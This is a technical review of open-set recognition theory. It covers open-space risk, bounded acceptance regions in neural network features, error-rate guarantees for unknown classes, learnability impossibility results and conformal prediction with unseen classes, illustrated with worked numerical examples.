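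In the published setting, OpenMax adjusts the ten highest scores. It removes 90% of the highest, 80% of the second, and so on when the activation vector is far from every class mean. If the highest score is 100 and the rest are 0, the top class drops to 10, "unknown" gets 90, and OpenMax rejects the image. But if every score is about −100, removing 90% of the highest raises it to −10. The second rises to −20, while "unknown" gets −450, so the top class has a probability above 0.9999. Doubling all the scores moves the vector further from the class means and makes this probability higher, so OpenMax's accepted region, unlike the simpler rule's, is unbounded even in the activation space.

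Bendale and Boult tested AlexNet, a network with 1,000 known classes, on 50,000 images of those classes, 15,000 images of unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. A 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation vectors had an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

### Many images with the same features

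Even if the accepted activation vectors form a ball, this bounded set may include the features of images that look nothing like the training data. AlexNet, for example, maps an image of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, which is 154,587 numbers, to 1,000 scores. A network is a continuous function, and any continuous function from so many dimensions to so few must send some different inputs to the same output.

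A one-feature network for the dogs and frogs shows how this happens. Let the feature be

h = tanh(x₁ + x₂ − 4),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. This feature separates the two classes well, and the mean for the three dogs is 0.985.

| Input | Feature h | Distance from the dogs' mean feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dog at (3, 3) | 0.964 | 0.021 |
| Dogs at (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 0.995 | 0.010 |
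| Frog at (1, 1) | −0.964 | 1.949 |
| (100, 100) | 1.000 | 0.015 |
| (100, −94) | 0.964 | 0.021 |

A classifier that accepts features within 0.03 of the mean has a tiny positive region in feature space. But in the original plane, it accepts the entire half-space where x₁ + x₂ is above 5.88, the same kind of region that a linear SVM accepts.

Two things go wrong here. The feature discards a direction, as a linear projection does, so (100, −94) has the same feature as the dog at (3, 3). The feature also saturates, so beyond a certain point, moving further from the frogs hardly changes it. In feature space, the point at (100, 100) is therefore closer to the dogs' mean than one of the training dogs is. Bendale and Boult's theorem on transformed spaces covers only linear maps, so it does not apply to saturation.

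A designer can't forbid the network to merge inputs, because merging is much of what makes learned features useful. A good salmon detector should give similar features to a salmon in a river and a salmon on a plate. But the network learns only from the known classes which differences to ignore, and some of those differences may distinguish an unknown class.

Bendale and Boult argue that matching a class mean is hard for an attacker, who has to reproduce the pattern of the other 999 scores as well as a high score for the chosen class. They hope that any image that matches the mean will also look like the class to a person. The theorem does not support that hope, and an attacker who can adjust 154,587 numbers in the image has plenty of freedom to satisfy 1,000 conditions. In their 2019 survey, Boult, Cruz and colleagues, including two founders of the theory, conceded that the mapping in deep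 networks is not well behaved and that current techniques were insufficient.

### Bounds that every network satisfies

Measuring open space in the inputs instead has the opposite problem. Pixel values have fixed limits, such as 0 and 255, so any set of accepted images is bounded. The same is true of the scaled network records in the W-SVM test.

Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* that bounded inputs to a deep network give bounded features. Their proof assumes bounded activation functions, the non-linear functions inside the layers. The conclusion also holds for the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) and is unbounded, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has bounded outputs.

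They then give any classifier bounded open-space risk by adding a single rule, which rejects features outside a box that contains every output the network can produce. The rule therefore never rejects an image, and even a classifier that labels every possible image as a known class would have bounded open-space risk. Jafarzadeh, Boult and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of a provable bound from their definitions. They added that overlap between known and unknown features is at least as serious a problem as distant features.

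Some methods build a bound in by scaling every feature vector to length 1, as *SphOR* does. All the features then lie on a sphere, but a classifier that accepts the entire sphere still rejects nothing. What matters is how much of the sphere each class takes up. *LoFT* (2025), which describes a method for fine-tuning large networks when some classes have few examples, gives a formula for this. A class accepts features within an angle θ of its central direction. If unknown inputs were spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the chance that the class accepts one would be at most

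exp(−d cos²θ / 2).

With 512 dimensions, the limit is below 10⁻²⁷ for an angle of 60 degrees, 0.04% for 80 degrees and 14% for 85 degrees. At 90 degrees it is 100%, which gives no information. The accepted region is bounded in all four cases. The even spread is an assumption, much like the Principle of Indifference in the 2013 paper, and learned features may not be spread evenly.

An experiment with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them, also suggests that size matters more than boundedness. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, treat each unit inside a network as a small classifier that accepts an input when its output is positive. A ReLU accepts every positive input, however large. They replaced it with a tent function,

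max(0, δ − |z|),

which is positive only when z is between −δ and δ. They prove that a tent has bounded open-space risk and a ReLU does not, but concede that every unit in a real network is "practically bounded" because its inputs are finite. The benefit they claim is a much smaller range.

Every tent is bounded whatever its width δ, but the width greatly affected accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, a network with freely learned widths was only 2.4% accurate against projected gradient descent, a strong attack. When Rozsa and Boult added a penalty that favours narrow tents, this accuracy rose to 88.4% at the best setting, with almost no loss on unaltered digits. With a stronger penalty, accuracy under attack fell to 67.6%.

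The 88.4% accuracy probably overstates the network's robustness. The attack had direct access to the network, yet altered images made for a different network lowered accuracy further, to 83.9%. An attacker with direct access should do at least as much damage. The direct attack was probably weaker because it follows gradients, and the flat parts of the tents have none.

### New definitions of open space

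Jang and Kim define open space by a classifier's output instead of by distance, because they argue that balls around the training examples suit only a few older models. Their one-vs-rest network gives each known class its own small network on top of shared features, with an output between 0 and 1. A point is in open space if the classifier accepts it but its output is more than a margin r below the lowest output for any training example of the class.

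They prove that a high enough threshold brings the open-space risk to zero. This follows almost directly from the definition of open space, which includes only the low-scoring points that the threshold removes and leaves out distant points with high scores.

The linear SVM for the dogs and frogs gives its lowest-scoring dog a probability of 0.73, so with r = 0.1, any threshold above 0.63 gives zero open-space risk under the new definition. A threshold of 0.65 accepts all three dogs, but the positive region is still a half-space that includes (100, 100), and its risk under the 2013 definition is close to 1.

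Jang and Kim have a reason to expect better from their networks, which can learn curved regions that fit a class more closely than a half-space. But a ReLU network divides its feature space into polyhedra and is linear within each one, so along any straight line away from the data, the score eventually only rises, only falls or stays constant. The positive region is bounded only if the score eventually stays below the threshold in every direction, and training does not enforce this. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method had a higher F-measure than OpenMax and three other network methods once openness rose well above 10%. This result is evidence that the classifier works well, but it does not show that the positive region stays within a limited distance of the data.

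Many papers on deep networks mention open-space risk without calculating it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes OpenMax as a way to reduce the risk, and notes that most of the literature aims to improve accuracy. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) calls it "almost impossible" to confine open space directly, because it contains so many potential unknowns. The paper's method learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside that class, and approximates the space of unknowns with bounded regions around these points. The paper says that one term of the training objective "can be viewed as managing open space risk", and *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) uses similar words. This wording interprets the objective but doesn't prove anything about the trained network.

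Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, adopt the same wording. Their system first decides whether an input is known, and if it is, a second network classifies it. They define open space as everything outside the region that the known classes occupy in the first network's features. Training pushes the known classes away from a set of known negatives, which they say bounds the open space "indirectly". They offer no proof, and their decision rule bounds the region it rejects instead of the region it accepts. It accepts an input as known if its features are more than a set distance from the mean of the known negatives. Suppose there is one feature, the known classes lie around 0, the known negatives have a mean of 10 and the distance is 5. The rule rejects values from 5 to 15 and accepts all others, including one million.

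The cascade nevertheless scored well, with an AUROC of 0.975 on CIFAR10, compared with 0.781 for the best method trained without known negatives. But Brignac and Mahalanobis trained it on half of the classes that they call unknown. On TinyImageNet, training on half of these classes gave an AUROC of 0.724, while training on a tenth gave 0.525, barely better than guessing. The cascade's success seems to depend on having good examples of what to reject.

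### A bound around fixed prototypes

The strongest recent result uses a fixed point, or prototype, for each known class, and training pulls the features of that class toward it. *Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) studies a rule that divides the distance from an input's features to the nearest prototype by the average distance to the other prototypes. The rule accepts the input if this ratio is at most θ.

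They prove that for any θ between 0 and 1 the accepted features lie inside balls around the prototypes. If a prototype is on average A away from the others, its ball has radius

θA / (1 − θ).

This is the same triangle-inequality argument that bounds the open-set nearest-neighbour classifier. In one of their examples, four prototypes are all 81.6 units apart, and the radius is 20.4 units for θ = 0.2, 81.6 for θ = 0.5 and 734 for θ = 0.9. The theorem makes no assumption about unknown inputs, but it applies only to the features, so unknown images with features similar to those of known classes remain a problem.

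Sharma and Mourya go on to bound the share of unknown inputs that the rule accepts. This does require an assumption. After scaling to a common length, the features of unknown inputs must point almost equally often in every direction. For C known classes in d dimensions, the limit is

C · exp(−(d − 1)t²/2) + C · δ,

where t is close to 1 when θ is small, and δ measures how far the directions depart from an even spread. They checked the formula with 5,000 artificial unknowns spread evenly over a sphere, using four classes and θ = 0.2:

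| Dimensions d | Unknowns accepted | Upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 66% |
| 8 | none | 17% |
| 16 | none | 0.5% |
| 32 | none | 0.0004% |

The term with δ makes the limit hard to use on real data. Random variation alone gave an estimated δ of 0.044 for 1,500 artificial unknowns with a perfectly even spread. With four classes, that adds about 17 percentage points to the limit. All the experiments on real images also used only eight dimensions, for which the limit is 12% with four known classes and above 100% with 80, even if δ = 0 and θ is as small as possible.

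The experiments compared the ratio with other ways of scoring the same learned features. The figures are AUROC in per cent, so 50 is guessing:

| Images | Known and unknown classes | Ratio to prototypes | Best score on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 4 and 10 | 63.9 | 82.6 (nearest neighbours) |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 and 50 | 60.4 | 81.7 (softmax probability) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 20 | 51.8 | 70.4 (nearest neighbours) |
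| Blood cells | 4 and 4 | 71.6 | 82.3 (softmax probability) |
| Colon tissue | 6 and 3 | 82.0 | 82.0 (the ratio itself) |

The nearest-neighbour score measures distance to the closest training features, so a threshold on it also gives a bounded region. The gap of almost 19 points on CIFAR+10 is therefore between two bounded rules, one of which follows the training data much more closely. The softmax probability gives no bound and still beats the ratio on two datasets. ODIN, which rescales the raw scores and slightly alters the input before applying softmax, also gives no bound. An ordinary network with ODIN had the best result on all three CIFAR tests, at 87.1, 86.1 and 72.2.

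## From bounded volume to error rates on unknown classes

Open-space risk measures volume, but people who use a classifier care about its mistakes. The relevant mistake is a false acceptance, in which the classifier labels an unknown input as a known class. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts. To calculate this rate from a volume, a designer has to assume something about where unknown inputs fall.

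### Unknown inputs spread evenly

The most convenient assumption is that unknown inputs fall evenly across a large ball. The chance that one lands in the positive region is then that region's share of the ball's volume. A positive region with an area of 50 inside a disc of radius 100 covers 50 of 31,416 square units, so the classifier accepts 0.16% of unknown inputs. The 2013 ratio divides by the accepted volume instead of the volume of the whole ball.

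The size of the ball is part of the assumption. The same region would accept 16% of unknown inputs if the radius were 10 and 0.0016% if it were 1,000. The training data do not show which radius is right.

A limit also holds when unknown inputs are spread unevenly. If their density is everywhere at most M times that of an even spread, the false acceptance rate is at most M times the region's share of the volume. In the example, M = 10 gives a limit of 1.6%. If M is above 628, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

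### The smallest region that holds the known data

If unknown inputs are spread evenly, the best positive region is the smallest one that still accepts a required share of the known class. Statisticians call this region a minimum-volume set.

Suppose that salmon lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and that the lengths of unknown fish fall evenly between 0 and 100 cm. Each of these regions accepts 95% of salmon:

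| Accepted lengths | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 40.2 to 59.8 cm | 19.6% |
| 41.2 to 61.6 cm | 20.4% |
| 41.8 cm and above | 58.2% |

The region from 40.2 to 59.8 cm is the minimum-volume set. It contains exactly the lengths at which the density of salmon is above a certain level. Any other region with 95% of the salmon must leave out some of these lengths and include others where salmon are rarer, so it must cover a greater total length to contain the same share.

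A designer has to estimate this set from training data, for example with a one-class SVM. Schölkopf and colleagues bounded the probability that a new member of the class falls outside a slightly enlarged version of the accepted region. But a region can hold the right share of the class and still be larger than necessary. Their method makes the region small in the kernel's implicit space, which is not the same as giving it a small volume in the feature space.

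Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, proved that the one-class SVM can nevertheless find density level sets like the one above. As the number of training examples grows, if the Gaussian kernel narrows at a suitable rate and the regularisation strength stays fixed, the function the SVM learns approaches the density of the known data, rescaled and cut off at 1. Suppose the designer accepts every point where this function exceeds a threshold below 1. The probability the accepted region holds, minus a fixed penalty per unit of volume, then approaches the value for the true level set. The SVM's usual offset corresponds to a threshold of exactly 1, so the theorem applies only if the designer lowers it.

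The known data must also have a bounded density and lie within a bounded region. Even then, convergence can be very slow in many dimensions. In the most favourable case that Vert and Vert work out, their limit on the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−2/(4 + 3d)),

where n is the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the limit takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 131,000 times as much in ten.

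### Unknown inputs near the known data

If half of all unknown inputs fall inside the accepted region of area 50, the false acceptance rate is 50%. The rate would be the same if the region had an area of 0.005 and half of the unknown inputs still fell inside it. Without an assumption about the unknown inputs, no positive volume, however small, guarantees a false acceptance rate below 100%, because all unknown inputs could fall inside the region.

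The salmon classifier that accepts lengths from 40.2 to 59.8 cm can do very well or very badly:

| Lengths of unknown fish | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 80 cm, standard deviation 5 cm | 0.003% |
| Even from 0 to 100 cm | 19.6% |
| Normal, mean 55 cm, standard deviation 5 cm | 83% |
| Same distribution as salmon | 95% |

For unknown fish with a mean length of 55 cm, a classifier that accepts every length below 58.2 cm does better than the minimum-volume set. It also keeps 95% of the salmon, but it accepts only 74% of the unknown fish. Mathematically, its region is unbounded because it has no lower limit. So when unknown classes lie close to known ones, a classifier with an unbounded region can do as well as or better than one with a bounded region, which is consistent with the PI-SVM's near-tie with the open-set SVM.

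### The same inputs in different features

Like the 2013 ratio, a region's share of a whole ball depends on the choice of features. The salmon classifier accepts the same fish in every row here:

| Feature | Share of the feature's range that the classifier accepts |
|---|---|
| Length | 19.6% |
| Cube of length, roughly proportional to weight | 14.9% |
| Fraction of salmon that are shorter than this fish | 95% |

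Each row gives the false acceptance rate if unknown fish fall evenly along that feature, and they can't fall evenly along all three.

The minimum-volume set also changes. If the designer uses the cube of the length, the smallest region with 95% of the salmon runs from about 39 to 59 cm, so the classifier rejects a fish of 59.5 cm. With the third feature, there is no single smallest region, because salmon are spread evenly along it by construction and every region with 95% of the salmon covers 95% of the range. One such region rejects only the most typical salmon, those within about 0.3 cm of the average length.

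*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes the general argument from the change-of-variables formula for probability densities. A transformation lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it compresses the space. A method that rejects low-density inputs can therefore reject different inputs when the features change, even if its density model is exact. The paper recommends building prior knowledge into such methods explicitly.

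Schölkopf and colleagues noted in 2000 that changing the coordinates changes density values but not the probability that a region contains. A statement such as "the region holds 95% of salmon" therefore means the same thing in any features that keep the same information, and so does a false acceptance rate. Several later theories try to control error rates directly, and each needs its own assumption about the unknown inputs.

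### A guarantee from unlabelled data

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) bases its guarantee on collected data that already contain unknown inputs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability and up to a chosen small error. In the paper's example, a survey of freshwater insects, biologists have a set of labelled specimens from the species they study and a new, unlabelled sample that includes some specimens of other species.

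The method needs a clean dataset with known classes only, a mixed dataset in which a fraction α of the examples are unknown, and an anomaly detector trained on the clean data. The detector gives each example a score, which should be higher for stranger examples. For any threshold, let F₀ be the fraction of known inputs that score below it, Fₐ the fraction of unknown inputs and Fₘ the fraction of the mixture. Since the mixture contains the other two in known proportions,

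Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀)/α.

Suppose that α is 10%, and that 90% of the clean data and 82% of the mixed data score below some threshold. Then Fₐ is (0.82 − 0.81)/0.1, or 10%. If the classifier rejects everything above this threshold, it accepts 10% of unknown inputs and wrongly rejects 10% of known ones. Calculating these rates doesn't require any labeled unknown examples.

The calculation is sensitive to sampling error, however. If the true figure for the mixture is 0.83 instead of 0.82, the false acceptance rate is 20% instead of 10%. This is why the method needs so much data when unknown inputs are rare. The theorem of Liu and colleagues requires the number of examples n in each dataset to satisfy

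n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)².

The classifier then detects at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of unknown inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, where q is the false acceptance rate that the designer aims for. With q, ε and δ all set to 5%, the target is to detect at least 90% of unknown inputs:

| Share of unknown inputs in the mixed data | Examples needed in each dataset |
|---|---|
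| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |

These requirements are pessimistic. In a test on artificial data with 10,000 examples per dataset and 10% unknown inputs, the method detected 97.5% of the unknowns on average, close to its target of 98%. The theorem would have required about 862,000 examples to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. But the average detection rate fell to 71% with 100 examples per dataset and 1% unknown inputs, where a mixed dataset contains about one unknown example.

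The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the anomaly detector or on whether the positive region is bounded. Even a detector that gave random scores could detect 95% of unknown inputs, by rejecting 95% of all inputs. A better detector rejects fewer known inputs, which lowers the false alarm rate. On six standard datasets, with a target detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

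Designers rarely know α exactly. The guarantee still holds with an upper bound on α if unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones, but using an upper bound causes more false alarms. In the tests, overestimating α by up to one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

Future unknown inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data, although their share may change. This assumption is plausible for insects from the same river, but it fails if a new kind of unknown appears later. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversarial settings, in which someone chooses the unknown inputs to defeat the classifier.

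### A learning bound without unknown examples

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, use no data from unknown classes. They add up a classifier's errors on known and unknown classes, with a weight on each, and study how quickly this total can approach the lowest that its family of classifiers allows. Under their assumptions, the remaining gap shrinks at nearly 1/√n, the usual rate for closed-set learning, where n is the number of training examples from known classes.

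The proof replaces the real unknown inputs with artificial ones, spread evenly over the part of the feature space where no known class occurs. This resembles the Principle of Indifference in the 2013 paper, but here the real unknown inputs do not have to be evenly spread. The substitution works because the proof instead assumes that some classifier in the family separates known from unknown inputs perfectly.

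For example, suppose that salmon are always between 40 and 60 cm long and unknown fish never are. A classifier that accepts exactly the lengths from 40 to 60 cm makes no mistakes on the artificial unknown fish or on the real ones, whatever their lengths outside that range. So a designer can look for the perfect classifier with artificial examples and then use it on real fish.

The number of examples needed can still depend on the real unknown fish. If they all measure between 60 and 60.01 cm, a learned boundary at 60.02 cm would accept all of them, although it would accept almost none of the artificial fish. The 2021 paper's definition of learnability allows the required sample size to depend on the unknown distribution, so a designer who knows nothing about that distribution cannot calculate the required size.

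If known and unknown inputs overlap, perfect separation is impossible. Fang and colleagues prove a weaker bound for that case, with two extra terms. The first is the difference between the real unknown inputs and the artificial ones, measured using the family of classifiers. The second is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on both kinds of unknown. More training data from known classes does not reduce either term, and nobody can measure either one without examples of real unknown inputs.

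The paper turns the theory into a training method for neural networks. For every training example, the method generates three random points in the learned feature space, and an anomaly detector selects those that look unlike the known data. The network then learns to label these points "unknown". Because the random points are spread evenly, accepting fewer of them as known means accepting less of the feature space's volume.

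On an artificial dataset, accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 training examples, and the error stayed between 0.5/√n and 8/√n. The unknown inputs in this test were spread evenly, as the method simulates them. The results on photographs were less consistent. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known, the method's F-measure was 0.798 when the unknown images were cropped from ImageNet, compared with 0.840 for the best competing method. When the unknown images came from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, the method scored 0.839 and the same competing method scored 0.806.

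### Impossibility results

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any method can succeed at out-of-distribution detection without strong assumptions. In the paper, this task requires a classifier to name known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones, so it is the same as open-set recognition. The task is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough known examples, approaches the best achievable error at one rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to AUROC.

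If the combinations are unrestricted, the task is not learnable for any family of classifiers that can choose between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty comes from overlap. Suppose that unknown fish have the same distribution of lengths as salmon. The best classifier accepts everything if unknown fish make up 10% of the catch and rejects everything if they make up 90%, with an error of 10% in both cases. The training data contain only salmon either way, so an algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. Accepting half of the fish at random gives an error of 50% in both, and accepting any other share gives a higher error in one of them.

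Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the task remains unlearnable for many families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, including those produced by ordinary neural networks when the feature space is infinite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. In closed-set learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for success.

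Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that the task is still unlearnable when any classifier is allowed and the required number of examples can depend on the distributions. This is because a finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and either a known or an unknown class could fill each gap. If a fraction α of test inputs are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping distributions. With 10% unknown inputs, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a classifier that accepts every input as known.

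They also disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension suffices whenever the family contains a perfect classifier. In their counterexample, each classifier accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample of known inputs reveals which number to reject.

The two groups also found conditions that make the task learnable:

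| Condition | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and a finite number of possible inputs | Learnable with a large enough neural network | Fang and colleagues (2024) |
| Finitely many possible known distributions, and for each of them one classifier that is nearly optimal on the known data and on every possible unknown distribution | Learnable at a rate near 1/√n | Fang and colleagues (2024) |
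| An equal mixture of known and unknown inputs has a density between fixed limits, and some classifier in a suitably limited family makes no errors | Learnable at a rate near 1/√n | Fang and colleagues (2024) |
| Unknown inputs are more than a known distance τ from anything the known classes can produce | Learnable, but the required sample size may depend on the distributions | Garov and Chaudhuri |
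| No overlap, and either the known or the unknown density changes no faster than a known limit | Learnable, but the required sample size may depend on the distributions | Garov and Chaudhuri |

Digital images meet the finiteness condition in the first row, but this helps little in practice because there are 256^154,587 possible images with 154,587 pixel values, each from 0 to 255. The density limits in the third row play the same role as the factor M in the even-spread calculation, because they prevent unknown inputs from being concentrated in a small volume that the classifier wrongly accepts.

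The condition on distance gives a practical meaning to r, the radius of the balls around positive training examples in Bendale and Boult's definition of open space. A classifier with zero open-space risk accepts almost nothing outside these balls. If it accepts nothing at all outside them, every accepted input is within r of a known example. If r is also at most τ, and every unknown input is more than τ from anything a known class can produce, the classifier accepts no unknown inputs, so the bound on the positive region guarantees an error rate of zero on them.

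The distance τ has to come from outside the training data, which contain no unknown inputs to measure it with. The classifier also needs enough examples to cover the known classes. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a designer can fix the sample size in advance if the data from the known classes lie within a region whose diameter is known. That sample size can be very large, because covering a square with sides of 10τ takes at least 32 discs of radius τ, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same sides takes at least 3.9 billion balls of that radius. With fewer examples, the classifier still accepts no unknown inputs, but it rejects many known ones.

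### Conformal prediction with unseen classes

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to any classifier. It gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard version assumes that every possible label appears in the data. If half of new inputs belong to unseen classes, its sets can contain the right label at most half the time.

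In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a "joker" label that stands for every class not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they use an idea close to the Good–Turing estimator, a classical formula for the probability that the next observation belongs to a new species. If a biologist has labelled photographs of 1,000 fish and 49 species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is 49/1,000, or 4.9%.

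The simplest test of whether the next fish could be new uses the p-value

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1),

where M₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and n the number of examples. Here it is 50/1,001, or 5.0%. The method leaves out the joker only when the p-value is no larger than a limit that the designer chooses. A more useful version also looks at the features. It counts only those single examples that look at least as much like the common species as the new fish does. If there are four of these, the p-value is 5/1,001, or 0.5%, and with a limit of 1% the method can leave out the joker. The species seen once thus serve as stand-ins for the species not seen at all.

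A second test checks whether the input could belong to a class already seen. The results of the two tests determine whether the set contains known labels, the joker, or both. The designer divides the permitted error among the two tests and the ordinary conformal prediction. If these shares are fixed in advance, the set contains the right answer with at least the chosen probability. Xie and colleagues also use the data to tune the shares, which can invalidate the guarantee in theory, although coverage was maintained in their experiments.

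The guarantee averages over known and unseen classes. With a limit of 1% on the first test, at most 1% of all inputs are new and get a prediction set without the joker. If 4.9% of inputs are new, the method misses at most about a fifth of them. If only 1% are new, the guarantee would still hold if the method missed all of them. Including the joker is also weaker than rejecting the input, because the set may also contain several known labels.

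The method makes no assumption about distance or volume, only that the labelled data and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New classes must therefore appear in use the same way they appeared during data collection. A biologist who labels every fish in the order of the catch may meet this condition, but the usual open-set experiment does not, because it deliberately removes the unknown classes from the training data. The 2013 face experiment trained on 35 images of each of 12 people, so no one appeared exactly once, and the p-value for a new person would be 1/421, or 0.24%, for every test image. With a limit of 1% on the first test and no error allowed for the second, the method would never include the joker, even in the test with 82 strangers.
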